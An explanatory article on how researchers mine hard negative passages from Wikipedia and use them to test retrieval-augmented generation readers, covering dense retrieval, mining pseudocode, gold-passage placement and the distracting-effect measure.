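# Hard negative passages from Wikipedia as a stress test for retrieval-augmented generation

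## What is a hard negative passage, and why put one in front of a RAG system?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of answering questions with a language model that is first given relevant passages from a collection such as Wikipedia or a company's files. The passages supply facts that the model never learned in training or learned badly. A search component, called the retriever, searches the collection and returns a short list of passages. The language model, called the reader, then uses the question and the passages to write the answer.

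The passages a retriever returns are seldom all useful. Some match the question closely in topic and wording but do not answer it, and the reader model may take its answer from one of them. Such a passage is called a hard negative. It is "negative" because it does not answer the question and "hard" because a retriever ranks it near the top anyway. Researchers collect hard negatives, very often from Wikipedia, and place them in the reader model's input to test whether it can still pick out the answer, or abstain when no passage contains one.

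### One question, start to finish

*The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2024) takes its running example, "who owned the millennium falcon before han solo", from Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google queries whose answers lie in Wikipedia pages. The paper's collection is the English Wikipedia of 20 December 2018, cut into about 21 million passages of 100 words. The prompt tells the model to extract an answer of at most five tokens (word pieces) from the documents, or to reply NO-RES if none contains it. The passages come next, then the question. Llama 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, received two passages about Solo and his ship, followed by one from the article on the spaceship that tells how Solo won it from Lando Calrissian at cards. The model wrongly answered "Han Solo".

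In the paper, the model gives the same wrong answer when the prompt contains only the Calrissian passage, and the right answer when passages on a novelist and on Android versions are added to it. The example therefore illustrates the task but cannot show that the look-alike passages caused the mistake. Showing that requires averages over thousands of questions.

The retriever in this experiment was a dense one, meaning that it compares vectors. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, describe a widely used version, known as DPR. One neural network, E_Q, turns the question q into a vector of 768 numbers. Another, E_P, turns each passage p into a vector of the same length. The score of a passage is the dot product of the two:

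sim(q, p) = E_Q(q) · E_P(p)

The retriever scores each passage by multiplying the two vectors position by position and adding up the products, then returns the k passages with the highest scores. Because each network encodes its input separately, the system can encode the whole collection in advance. Encoding 21 million passages took about 8.8 hours on eight GPUs, and building the search index took another 8.5 hours. After that, the system handled 995 questions a second.

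Sparse retrievers match words instead. BM25, the usual one, scores a passage on the question words it contains, giving rare words more weight. Karpukhin and colleagues give the example "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" A passage about the actor who played "the villain Sauron" answers the question without containing "bad guy". BM25 would have trouble finding that passage, while a dense retriever can place "bad guy" and "villain" close together. On Natural Questions, DPR put an answering passage in its top 20 for 78.4% of questions, compared with 59.1% for BM25. BM25 did better on SQuAD, with 68.8% to DPR's 63.2%. SQuAD's annotators wrote each question with the passage in front of them and so reused its words.

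Dense retrieval is fast because the system computes each passage's vector before anyone asks a question, but that means a single vector of 768 numbers has to serve every question. Such a vector can capture a passage's topic far better than whether the passage answers a particular question. Many systems therefore add a reranker, a slower model that reads the question and passage together and reorders the top results.

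### Gold, relevant, distracting and random passages

Cuconasu and colleagues sort passages by their relation to the question. The gold passage is the one that the dataset's annotators marked as containing the answer. Relevant passages are all those that contain the answer and help to give it, including the gold passage and perhaps others that the annotators never saw among the collection's 21 million. Distracting passages resemble the question but lack the answer. If someone asks for the colour of Napoléon's horse, a passage on the colour of his first wife Joséphine de Beauharnais's horse is distracting because it covers the same period and household. Random passages are unrelated to the question, and the experimenters draw them from the corpus at random.

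Cuconasu and colleagues took their distracting passages from the retriever's highest-scoring results, leaving out the relevant ones, so these passages are hard negatives in the sense given above. Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026) use "distractor" more broadly in *MUDDLE*, a benchmark for questions about long documents, to cover both random documents and hard negatives. The broader usage is more convenient because tests usually need both, with random passages as the control. If a reader does worse with ten hard negatives than with ten random passages of the same length, the extra text alone cannot explain the difference.

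*The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes hard negatives, which are hard for the ranker, from distracting passages, which distract the reader (the model that writes the answer). The two properties often occur together, but a passage can fool the retriever without distracting a given reader. A high rank therefore suggests that a passage will be difficult for the reader but doesn't guarantee it.

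### From training retrievers to testing readers

Hard negatives began as training material. To train a dense retriever, one shows it a question with a passage that answers it (p⁺) and several that do not (p⁻), and adjusts the networks to reduce the loss

L = −log ( exp(sim(q, p⁺)) / [ exp(sim(q, p⁺)) + Σ exp(sim(q, p⁻)) ] )

The loss falls when the answering passage scores high relative to the others. Datasets supply the answering passages, but researchers have to choose the negatives from millions of candidates. Karpukhin and colleagues first reused the gold passages of the other questions in the same training batch as negatives. They then added one "hard" negative per question, a passage that BM25 ranked high but that did not contain the answer string. With batches of 32 questions, this raised the share of Natural Questions development questions with an answering passage in the top five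 from 52.1% to 65.0%. Adding a second BM25 negative did not improve the result further.

BM25 negatives mainly teach a model to tell apart passages that share words. Alternatively, the model can find its own negatives during training. Gillick, Kulkarni and colleagues did this in *Learning Dense Representations for Entity Retrieval* (2019), where the task was to link a name in a text to the right one of 5.7 million Wikipedia entries. They trained a first model on random negatives, had it retrieve the ten nearest entries for each name, and used every entry it ranked above the correct one as a new negative. Then they resumed training and repeated the cycle.

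Xiong, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Nearest Neighbor Negative Contrastive Learning for Dense Text Retrieval*, brought the idea to passage search under the name ANCE. They argue that only a few passages in a large corpus are hard to tell from the right one, so a random batch almost never includes any. If 100 of 21 million passages are confusable with the answer, a batch of 128 random passages has about one chance in 1,600 of containing one. The rest already score far below the answering passage, so they contribute almost nothing to the loss and the model learns almost nothing from them. ANCE therefore searches the entire corpus with a recent copy of the model, samples negatives from the top 200 results, and refreshes the index as training goes on. On MS MARCO, a web search benchmark, the mean reciprocal rank was 0.261 with random negatives, 0.299 with BM25 negatives and 0.330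 with ANCE. This metric averages one divided by the position of the first relevant passage, counting zero if none is in the top ten.

Testing with retrieved look-alikes is older than these training methods. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) is a set of Wikipedia questions that require facts from two paragraphs. One setting mixes the two gold paragraphs with eight "distractors" that a word-matching search returned for the question. In later work, Luo and colleagues say they borrow "hard negatives" from dense retrieval to use as a test condition.

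Labelling mistakes matter more when hard negatives are used to test a system than when they are used to train one. Annotators rarely mark every passage that answers a question, so mining picks up some false negatives, passages labelled as negatives that do answer it. Gillick and colleagues could ignore this problem because a name in context has one correct entry, but they warned that for tasks such as image captioning, mined negatives might turn out to be unlabelled positives. During training, a false negative pushes the vector of a good passage away from its question. *RocketQA* (2020) found that its retriever improved when a stronger model first removed such passages. But *Condenser* (2021) reports a gain from mined negatives without this filtering, and suggests that its better retriever may have found better negatives. The harm to training therefore varies with the model. It acts as noise,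 because the wrong updates are scattered among many more correct ones, and researchers can measure the net effect on separate data.

In a test, the score depends on passages being labeled correctly. Suppose a prompt is meant to hold only hard negatives, so the correct response is to abstain. If one passage does contain the answer and the reader finds it, the scorer records a failure even though the reader responded correctly. If the gold passage is also present, a false negative has the opposite effect, because a second copy of the answer makes the prompt easier than it appears. Adding more questions does not fix either error, because each biases the average in one direction. Amiraz and colleagues point out that testers have one advantage over trainers, because they know the reference answer and can use a filter to look for it.

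### In the context or in the corpus

A researcher can put hard negatives directly into the reader's prompt or leave them in the collection for the retriever to find. HotpotQA had both designs from the start: the ten-paragraph setting, and a "full wiki" setting in which the system must search the first paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles. Yang and colleagues made a separate test set of 7,405 questions for each setting, because sharing one set would have let full-wiki systems look for the gold paragraphs among the ten.

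Placing the passages directly in the prompt tests the reader model alone. The experimenter knows whether the answer is there, so a wrong answer can be attributed to the reader rather than to retrieval. The experimenter can also change the negatives while keeping the prompt the same length. In *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) gave two small models a gold excerpt with 19 top-ranked BM25 negatives, then replaced 15 of the negatives with excerpts from far down the ranking. Accuracy partly recovered. Neither length nor the number of passages can explain the recovery, because both prompts held 20 excerpts of about 50 words each.

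Leaving the hard negatives in the corpus tests the whole system. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) pairs 830 difficult questions with a fixed collection of 100,195 web documents, with an average of 6.1 evidence documents and about 76 negatives per question. It tests search agents, which are language models that run several searches and read the results before answering. GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions correctly when it searched with BM25 and 70.1% with a strong dense retriever, while GPT-4.1 answered 14.6% and 35.4%. Only the retriever changed between each model's two scores, so the scores measure the model and retriever together, and we can learn little from them about how either model handles a misleading document once it has retrieved one.

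Researchers still use this corpus design to test newer agents. *CORE* (2026) tests agents on the BrowseComp-Plus collection and on 232 questions over about six million Wikipedia articles, a collection large enough to contain many hard negatives without anyone adding them. In one experiment, *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) removed every document that supports an answer from the index but kept the hard negatives and irrelevant documents, so a correct answer should have to come from the model's own memory.

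### Why search returns such passages

A retriever returns k passages even when fewer than k answer the question. It ranks passages by their similarity to the question, so it fills the remaining places with passages that are close in topic but don't contain the answer. This happens in ordinary searches, both when the retriever finds no passage with the answer and when it finds fewer than k.

Retrievers often return passages that don't contain the answer. Cuconasu and colleagues checked whether the answer string occurred in the passages that Contriever, their dense retriever, returned for the Natural Questions test set. The top passage lacked it for 75% of questions, and all of the top ten lacked it for 39%. String matching is a rough measure, as they acknowledge, since a passage can give the answer in other words or contain the string by accident. In *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional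 Bias?*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) tested whether such passages mislead a model, using samples from three question sets. They called a non-answering passage highly distracting if a model that saw only that passage, and was allowed to abstain, answered anyway with a probability above 0.8. More than 60% of questions had at least one such passage among a dense retriever's top ten results. They used a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, for this test, and a stronger one might well be misled less often.

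Better search does not remove the problem. In the same experiments, the retrieval pipelines that found more answering passages also delivered more distracting ones. Amiraz and colleagues found that adding a reranker raised the average distracting effect of the non-answering passages in the top five. They reason that a passage that survives a second, more careful check looks more like an answer, and so is more likely to mislead the reader too.

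## How are hard negatives mined from Wikipedia, step by step?

To mine hard negatives from Wikipedia, researchers first turn a copy of it into an index that a dense retriever can search, a large job that they do only once. Then, for each question, they search the index once, delete a few passages and decide the order of the passages. In the pseudocode below, E_P and E_Q are the retriever's passage and question encoders, k is the number of passages in the finished context, and s is the number of distractors that come before the gold passage.

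```
Once for the whole corpus
 1  dump    = download Wikipedia as of one date
 2  P       = cut dump into 100-word passages
 3  V       = E_P(p) for every p in P
 4  index   = build index from V

Once per question q, with gold passage g and reference answers A
 5  v       = E_Q(q)
 6  ranked  = the N passages in index closest to v    (N well above k)
 7  ranked  = ranked minus g
 8  ranked  = ranked minus passages that answer q     (filter, using A)
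 9  D       = first k-1 passages of ranked
10  context = first s of D, then g, then the rest of D
11  prompt  = instruction + context + q
```

Three published tests follow this outline but differ in the details. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues) moved the gold passage around a long prompt to see where models overlook it. *The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu and colleagues) compared hard negatives with random passages. *HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2024) includes the procedure in a benchmark for models that accept very long inputs.

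### Choosing a dump and cutting it up

A dump is a file with the text of every Wikipedia article on a given date. Anyone can download one, so other teams can rebuild the same corpus, and it is large enough to hold close-but-wrong passages for almost any factual question. The main reason to use Wikipedia, though, is that question sets such as Natural Questions and HotpotQA are based on it. This let Yen and colleagues run several question sets against a single dump, from 1 August 2019, using KILT, a public collection that links each question to its gold passages. A company's own files would make a more realistic corpus, but they don't come with such questions.

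The date of the Wikipedia dump matters because facts change. Liu and colleagues used a dump from late 2018, as earlier work on Natural Questions had done, and it doesn't quite match the annotations. For the question "what nfl team does robert griffin iii play for", the annotated answer is "currently a free agent", but in the dump he plays for the Baltimore Ravens. A passage saying so lacks the annotated answer, so it can enter the context as a hard negative even though it was correct when the dump was made.

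The mismatch can also leave the corpus without any passage that gives the annotated answer. To reduce that problem, Cuconasu and colleagues added the gold passages from Natural Questions to their dump of 20 December 2018. This guarantees that the corpus contains the answer, which matters for experiments where the retriever has to find it, but it doesn't remove outdated passages already in the dump.

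These tests follow DPR in using 100-word passages, which makes results easier to compare. The length is a compromise. A longer passage packs more facts into one vector and uses up more of the reader model's context. Cuconasu and colleagues could fit at most 19 passages into the 4,096 tokens that Llama 2 accepts, and nine into models limited to 2,048. Passages of 50 words would double the number of vectors and more often separate an answer from the sentence that explains it.

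Cuconasu and colleagues cut the Wikipedia dump into passages that don't overlap. If each passage repeated the second half of the one before it, the neighbours of the gold passage would share its sentences. A search would probably rank them just behind it, but many would contain the answer and so couldn't serve as negatives. But cutting without overlap can separate a name from the "he" or "it" that refers to it. The prompt includes each passage's article title, which partly makes up for this.

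Liu and colleagues' paper gives the passage length as at most 100 tokens, but their released data describe the gold passages as chunks of approximately 100 words. The unit is more likely words, because 20 of the 2,655 twenty-passage prompts exceeded Llama 2's limit of 4,096 tokens. Twenty passages of 100 tokens would total only about 2,000 tokens, plus titles and instructions. The data are therefore the better guide for rebuilding the test.

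### Embedding the passages and searching them

The retriever next turns every passage into a vector. Contriever, the dense retriever in *The Power of Noise*, produces one vector for each token in its last layer and averages them into a single list of 768 numbers. With the gold passages added, the corpus has 21,035,236 passages. At the usual 4 bytes per number, the index takes

21,035,236 × 768 × 4 bytes = 64,620,244,992 bytes, or about 64.6 GB

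The vectors take up more room than the text. One vector occupies 3,072 bytes, while 100 English words take about 600 characters, and the whole corpus takes about 25 GB in memory, according to the code notes of Cuconasu and colleagues. A retriever with 1,024 numbers per vector would need 86.2 GB. Many graphics processors cannot hold the 64.6 GB index, so the code can split it into parts and load them onto separate processors. Storing each number in 2 bytes also helps, because it halves the index to 32.3 GB, though it introduces some rounding. The sample code in BGE's *Hard Negatives*, a tutorial for a family of embedding models, enables this option.

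Cuconasu and colleagues searched the index with FAISS, an open-source library for comparing vectors. They used an index type called IndexFlatIP, which stores the vectors as they are ("Flat") and compares them by inner product, or dot product ("IP"). The search is exact, so it scores every passage in the corpus. That takes 21,035,236 × 768, or about 16.2 billion, multiplications per question and some 43 trillion for 2,655 questions, which a few graphics processors can finish in minutes.

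Approximate search avoids most of this work. One common method sorts the vectors into groups beforehand and compares the question only with vectors in the nearest groups, so it misses any high-scoring passage in a group it skips. *Toward Optimal Search and Retrieval for RAG* (2024) reports that lowering search accuracy had only minor effects on RAG performance and could save time and memory.

That finding is about a whole system's answers, whereas a test builder cares about which passages the search returns. If an approximate search finds 90% of the true top 19, about two of the 19 distractors will come from further down the ranking, making the context slightly easier than an exact search would. The missing passages also depend on the index settings, so a second team could get different distractors. A published test needs only one search per question, so there is little reason to use an approximate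 one.

The retriever has more influence on the result, because a "hard" negative is one that the retriever ranks high. Liu and colleagues used a version of Contriever fine-tuned on MS MARCO, a web search benchmark. Cuconasu and colleagues used the original, which was trained without labelled question-passage pairs. They also tested whether ADORE, a retriever trained on hard negatives, would pick less misleading passages. It didn't, as Llama 2's accuracy with one distractor in the prompt was 40.7% with ADORE's choice and 42.8% with Contriever's.

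### From a ranking to a set of distractors

The mining step can take just a few lines of code. BGE's tutorial encodes one query, fetches the 15 nearest documents, converts their positions in the index back into document numbers, and looks up which document the dataset marks as correct. The example uses SciFact, a set of scientific claims, but the code would be the same for Wikipedia.

The search has to retrieve more passages than the context needs, because the next two steps delete some of them. Passages that contain the answer tend to rank high, so more of the deletions come from the top of the list. The name of the search results file that Cuconasu and colleagues distribute ends in "at150", which suggests 150 results per question. Their contexts never hold more than 18 distractors, so 150 results are enough for most questions. If too few passages are left, the search has to retrieve more.

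The gold passage is easy to remove when the corpus includes it, because the dataset can record its number. Cuconasu and colleagues record it in their dataset, and they also filtered out duplicates when they added the gold passages. But a Wikipedia dump usually has its own version of the same paragraph, perhaps edited since or cut at a different word, with a different number. Only the filter for passages that answer the question can remove that version.

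In all three tests, that filter keeps passages that do not contain a reference answer. The same list of answers is also used to grade the reader, whose response counts as correct if it contains one of the listed strings. A gap in the list can therefore cause two errors. Cuconasu and colleagues note that the response "Roosevelt" counts as wrong if the list has only "President Roosevelt". By the same rule, a passage that gives the answer as "Roosevelt" would pass the filter as a distractor, and a reader that used it correctly would be marked wrong.

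The test builder takes the first k−1 of the remaining passages, so a larger context reaches further down the ranking. With 10 passages, all nine distractors come from near the top. In *HELMET* the context can reach 128K tokens (131,072). If a passage takes about 140 tokens, more than 900 fit, and the last distractors rank in the 900s. These are still close to the question compared with the rest of Wikipedia, but they are probably weaker than the first nine. A long context built this way therefore differs from a short one in both length and average distractor strength, and comparing the two contexts can't separate these effects.

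### Placing the gold passage and ordering the rest

The researcher then puts the gold passage back into the prompt at a chosen position. The position matters because, as *Lost in the Middle* found, models use information at the start or end of a long prompt better than information in the middle. In *The Power of Noise*, Llama 2 with 18 distractors answered 38% of questions correctly when the gold passage was next to the question and 18% when it was in the middle. A test with a single fixed position would measure the effect of that position along with the effect of the distractors.

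Liu and colleagues' released script takes the number of passages and the index of the gold passage as inputs. For contexts of 20 passages, their instructions use the indices 0, 4, 9, 14 and 19, which put the gold passage first, fifth, tenth, fifteenth and last. Each position requires its own set of 2,655 prompts, so the 20-passage setting alone takes 13,275 prompts per model. Liu and colleagues ran GPT-4 on only 500 questions with 20 passages each, because the full set of experiments would have cost more than $6,000.

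Cuconasu and colleagues named three positions for the gold passage by their distance from the question, which always comes at the end of the prompt. In "near", the gold passage comes directly before the question. In "mid", it has distractors on both sides. In "far", it follows the instruction and comes before all the distractors. They used the names differently in the notes published with their code. Their example for "far" puts the gold passage last of seven, which is "near" in the paper. Someone repeating the experiment should therefore set the position by its number rather than by its label.

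The distractors also need an order. Liu and colleagues listed them by decreasing relevance, as a search engine would, and kept that order wherever they placed the gold passage. The strongest distractors were therefore always near the top of the prompt, which could alone have affected how accuracy varied with the gold passage's position. To check, they shuffled the distractors and told the model that the order was random. Accuracy fell slightly when the gold passage came first and rose slightly when it was in the middle or at the end, but the curve of accuracy by position kept its shape.

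They also tried putting the question both before and after the passages, so that the model would have the question while processing them. This helped slightly when the gold passage came first and hurt slightly when it came later.

The prompt wording and the limit on answer length are also part of constructing the test. Cuconasu and colleagues cut every response off after 15 tokens. *The Powerless Noise* (2026), a reproduction of their experiments, found that this limit, the prompt, and always choosing the most probable next word together caused failures, mostly in prompts with few passages. Those failures made adding random passages look helpful, and the benefit disappeared with better prompts and output settings. Because the harm from distractors is measured against short contexts, a prompt that lowers short-context scores makes distractors look less harmful than they are.

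### Three constructions side by side

| | Liu and colleagues | Cuconasu and colleagues | Yen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 2,655 from Natural Questions | 10,000 from Natural Questions (training set) | Natural Questions, TriviaQA, PopQA and HotpotQA |
| Wikipedia dump | Late 2018 | 20 December 2018, with gold passages added | 1 August 2019 |
| Retriever | Contriever, fine-tuned on MS MARCO | Contriever, not fine-tuned | gte-large-en-v1.5 |
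| Gold passage | Annotated paragraph, cut to about 100 words | Annotated passage of up to 512 tokens | Annotated passage, or any passage containing the answer |
| Context size | 10, 20 or 30 passages | 1 to 19 passages | As many as fit, up to 128K tokens |
| Gold position | Five positions in the 20-passage setting | Near, mid or far | Six evenly spaced positions (HotpotQA: three shuffles) |

*Lost in the Middle* has the most tightly controlled design. From Natural Questions, it keeps only questions whose annotated answer passage is a paragraph rather than a list or table, so the gold passage is ordinary prose like the distractors. It also cuts the gold passage to about the same length as the distractors, so a model can't pick it out by size.

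Liu and colleagues released data files that let readers check each context. Each line holds a question, its accepted answers and the list of passages. For each passage, the file gives the title and text, the retriever's score, the original rank in the search results, whether any accepted answer appears in it, and whether it is the gold passage. The original rank is the most useful field because it shows where passages were left out. If a context jumps from rank 2 to rank 6, three passages are missing, and readers can look them up in the full search results, which are also published.

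Others have used these files without repeating the search. The post *lost in the middle replicates* reports reproducing some of the results with a compressed 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and the 10-passage files, which include all 2,655 questions at each of three gold positions.

*The Power of Noise* uses a larger set of questions and a more realistic corpus but has less control over the gold passage. Cuconasu and colleagues removed passages longer than 512 tokens from the corpus, along with questions whose gold passage exceeded that limit. Since 100 words of ordinary English come to far fewer than 512 tokens, the limit suggests that the gold passages kept the length they had in Natural Questions. Some would then be several times longer than the distractors around them, and the test would be easier if a model could use length as a clue to the gold passage.

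The researchers built a second kind of context for the 2,889 questions in their test set. It contains the passages the retriever returned, with no gold passage added by hand, plus random passages. The example command in their code puts the random passages first, so that the retrieved ones stay close to the question.

To build inputs for *HELMET*, Yen and colleagues fix a number of tokens, calculate how many passages fit, and fill the space with the top-ranked distractors. They contrast this with earlier benchmarks that filled long contexts with random passages, where the gold passage is often the only one that mentions the question's subject. Liu and colleagues, who also ran a version of their test with random passages, note that simple heuristics such as counting shared words can often identify the gold passage in that setting.

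*HELMET* also adapts the method to questions with more than one gold passage. Each HotpotQA question needs two paragraphs, so Yen and colleagues combine both with the top k−2 distractors and shuffle the whole context into three different orders. Moving the two passages through six positions each would have required 30 or more prompts per question. The benchmark evaluates only 100 samples per dataset, far fewer than the other two tests, which keeps runs with 128K-token prompts manageable. But small differences between models can easily be due to chance, since the standard error is about 5 percentage points with 100 questions and a true accuracy of 60%.

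### One context from start to finish

One record in the dataset from *The Power of Noise*, by Cuconasu and colleagues, shows how the lines of the pseudocode fit together. For the question "who owned the millennium falcon before han solo", the record lists one accepted answer, "Lando Calrissian", and gives the text of the gold passage and its number in the corpus, 20,995,349.

Contriever encodes the question, and FAISS ranks the corpus by similarity to it. The top passages should be about the ship, its owner and the films. The script removes passage 20,995,349 if it is on the list, then every other passage that contains "Lando Calrissian". Calrissian is a well-known character, so this step probably removes several good matches.

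The context in the paper's example has three passages, so k is 3 and the script needs two distractors. One comes from the article on Han Solo and says that he and Chewbacca had lost the ship to thieves before getting it back. The other comes from the article on the ship itself and mentions that "ownership has changed several times". Both are about who had the Falcon and when, so they look like answers without naming Calrissian. With s set to 2, the gold passage comes last, next to the question. The finished prompt is laid out like this:

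| Order | Content |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Extract an answer of at most five tokens from the documents, or reply NO-RES |
| First passage | "Han Solo": the ship lost to thieves and reclaimed |
| Second passage | "Millennium Falcon": several changes of ownership |
| Third passage (gold) | "Millennium Falcon": Solo wins the ship from Calrissian |
| Question | who owned the millennium falcon before han solo |

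Setting s to 0 would produce the "far" version of the same context, and setting it to 1 would produce the "mid" version. For the random-passage control, the script would skip the search. In Liu and colleagues' 20-passage design, the same question would need 19 distractors and would appear in five prompts.

The example also shows a weakness in line 8. A passage saying that Solo won the ship from "Lando", without the surname, would pass the filter because the accepted answer is the full name. It would then appear in the prompt as a distractor even though it gives the correct answer.

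### What readers already know about Wikipedia

The openness that makes Wikipedia convenient for testers has also made it standard training material for language models. A reader may therefore know the answer before it sees any passage. Liu and colleagues measured this by asking their questions with no passages at all, the closed-book setting, and again with only the gold passage:

| Model | No passages | Gold passage only |
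|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.1% | 88.3% |
| Claude-1.3 | 48.3% | 76.1% |
| LongChat-13B | 35.0% | 83.4% |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 31.5% | 81.9% |

The gold passage raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy by 32 points. The model could answer more than half of the questions without it, so a correct answer to one of those doesn't show that the model used the passage. MPT-30B-Instruct gained 50 points, which makes the effect of the passages easier to see. Both models date from 2023, and larger models trained since then have probably memorised more.

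The closed-book scores in *The Power of Noise* are much lower, from 4.9% for Phi-2 to 12.1% for MPT. The models were small, with 2.7 to 7 billion parameters, but the prompt may also have lowered the scores. According to the paper's code notes, the closed-book script gives the model only the task instruction and the question. If this is the same instruction as in the other experiments, a model that follows it would answer NO-RES because it has no documents, and the scores would understate what the models knew.

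Hard negatives most likely do less harm when the model already learned the answer in training. A passage about thieves may mislead a model that learned nothing about Lando Calrissian, but not one that learned about the films. If so, a test on Wikipedia underestimates how often the same model would make mistakes on a company's internal documents, whose contents it didn't learn in training.

Yen and colleagues tried to limit this effect with PopQA, a set of questions about lesser-known subjects. They kept only questions whose subject had a popularity score below 1,000, reasoning that a model is less likely to have memorised facts about obscure subjects. PopQA has no annotated gold passages, however, so they counted retrieved passages that contained the answer string as gold and the rest as hard negatives. A passage that contains the string by accident can therefore be used as the gold passage,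 and the context may then contain no passage that answers the question.

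## Which retrieved passages are hardest, and how is hardness measured?

Mining selects passages that are hard for the retriever, but a stress test needs passages that are hard for the reader. The value of mining therefore depends on how well the retriever's ranking predicts which passages mislead readers. To check this, researchers need to measure hardness using the reader.

### The distracting effect

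Amiraz and colleagues define such a measure, the distracting effect (DE). They give the model a question q and one passage p that does not answer it, and instruct it to reply NO-RESPONSE if the passage lacks the answer. The distracting effect is the probability that the model does anything else:

DE_q(p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

The correct response is always to abstain, because the passage never contains the answer. At a DE of 0.05 the model almost certainly abstains, and at 0.95 it almost certainly answers.

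Computing the DE score takes one pass through the model, which doesn't have to generate any text. The prompt consists of the instruction, the passage, the question and a ready-made answer, "NO-RESPONSE". The script reads the probability that the model assigned to the answer's first token, given the text before it, and subtracts that probability from 1. If the probability is 0.3, the DE is 0.7.

Because the script reads only that token, the score depends on how the model words a refusal. A model that would abstain by writing "The documents do not mention this" gives NO-RESPONSE a low probability, so it receives a high DE.

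Amiraz and colleagues considered two alternatives to DE, which were to compare the model's answers with and without the passage, or to add the passage to a prompt with an answering passage and check whether the response changed. They prefer DE because it always lies between 0 and 1, takes little compute, and comes from the tested model itself, without a compute-intensive reference model or extra passages. It also applies to tasks other than question answering, wherever a model has to tell relevant text from distracting text. They argue that it needs no assumption about what the model remembers from training.

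That last argument is the most doubtful. A model may ignore the instruction and answer from memory, and DE counts that answer as distraction even if it is correct. Amiraz and colleagues reply that they use DE to rank passages for the same question, and that answering from memory would affect all of those passages similarly. This is reasonable for rankings within one question, but they also call any passage with a DE above 0.8 "hard" and any passage below 0.2 "weak", whether or not the model already knows the answer.

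Yeh and Li (2026), in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, measure how much memory can matter. They split the questions in TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, by whether Gemma3-27B could answer them without any passage, then gave the model one distracting passage per question. They tested both the base model and the instruction-tuned version, which was trained further to follow instructions.

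| Gemma3-27B with one distracting passage | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, questions it knew | 79.5% | 15.8% | 4.7% |
| Base, questions it did not know | 14.8% | 72.4% | 12.8% |
| Instruction-tuned, questions it knew | 8.5% | 29.7% | 61.8% |
| Instruction-tuned, questions it did not know | 0.7% | 25.1% | 74.2% |

The base model answered 95.3% of the questions it knew, which would correspond to an average DE of about 0.95. But most of those answers were correct, so the passage misled the model in at most 16% of cases. DE suits the instruction-tuned model better because that model usually abstains. However, it answered 38.2% of the questions it knew and 25.8% of the others, so part of its DE depends on memory.

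DE therefore measures a passage's hardness only for models that follow the instruction to abstain. Falcon-3-3B, one of the models Amiraz and colleagues tested, often answered whether or not the passage was relevant. Its scores clustered near 1, which reflects the model's failure to abstain rather than the hardness of the passages.

### Rank, reranking and the choice of reader

Amiraz and colleagues used DE to test whether a retriever's ranking of passages predicts their effect on reader models. They took factual questions from Natural Questions, PopQA, TriviaQA and WebQuestions, and searched the Wikipedia dump of 20 December 2018 with E5-base, a dense retriever. In some runs they reordered the top 20 results with a BGE reranker. They dropped questions for which the search found no passage that answered them, which left 4,700, and used an entailment model to exclude passages that answered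 the question. The readers were seven open models from the Llama, Falcon and Qwen families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters.

For every retrieval method and every model, the average DE of the irrelevant passages fell further down the ranking. Cuconasu and colleagues found a similar pattern in their study of positional bias, which used BM25 and a different dense retriever, with DE close to 0 for passages far down the ranking. The mining procedure takes passages from the top down, so it favours the more misleading ones.

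The reranker raised the average DE in the top five by moving distracting passages up within the same set of 20. Reranking therefore makes a test that uses the top five harder, but a test that uses all 20 contains the same passages with or without it.

Most passages scored near one end of the scale or the other. For Llama-3.1-8B, 72% of the scores were below 0.2 or above 0.8, and for the Qwen models about 90% were. An average DE of 0.4 at a given rank therefore usually reflects a mix of passages that mislead the model almost every time and passages that hardly ever do.

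One passage had a DE of 1.00 for all seven models. The question was "When did One Piece first air on cartoon network?", and the reference answer is April 2005. The passage is about the same series on the same channel, but the date it gives, 29 September 2007, is for episodes dubbed by another company. Llama-3.2-3B answered with the 2007 date even when the prompt also included the gold passage.

The seven models largely agreed on which passages were more distracting than others, and their scores had high rank correlations. Amiraz and colleagues argue from this that the distracting effect (DE) is a property of the passage and depends little on the model. But a rank correlation compares only the order of the scores, so models can agree on the order while differing widely in how often they are wrong. For the question "When was the first airbag put in a car?", the search returned a passage on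 airbag patents from the early 1950s. Its DE was 0.95 for Qwen-2.5-3B and 0.00 for Qwen-2.5-7B. In every family, the 3-billion-parameter model was easier to distract than the larger models. One model's scores can therefore help a test builder order passages for another model, but they can't show how many of the passages will mislead it.

### Does the score predict wrong answers?

DE is measured with a single passage in the prompt, while real prompts usually contain several. Amiraz and colleagues therefore tested whether a high DE also predicts harm when the gold passage is present. Using Natural Questions, they paired the gold passage with either a weak or a hard distracting passage and averaged the results over both orders. They counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer.

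| Model | Accuracy with gold passage only | Points lost with a weak distractor | Points lost with a hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 80.9% | 5.4 | 11.5 |
| Falcon-3-3B | 78.5% | 4.4 | 11.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.6% | 3.2 | 11.1 |
| Falcon-3-7B | 84.1% | 2.6 | 10.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.4% | 2.0 | 8.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6% | 0.5 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.1% | 1.0 | 5.9 |

Adding a hard passage lowered accuracy by 5.9 to 11.5 points. Some of that loss may come from adding any second passage, so the weak passages serve as a control. Accuracy was 5 to 8 points lower with a hard passage than with a weak one, so most of the loss is associated with the hard passages' higher DE. Llama-3.3-70B lost the least, but its accuracy still fell from 81.1% to 75.2%.

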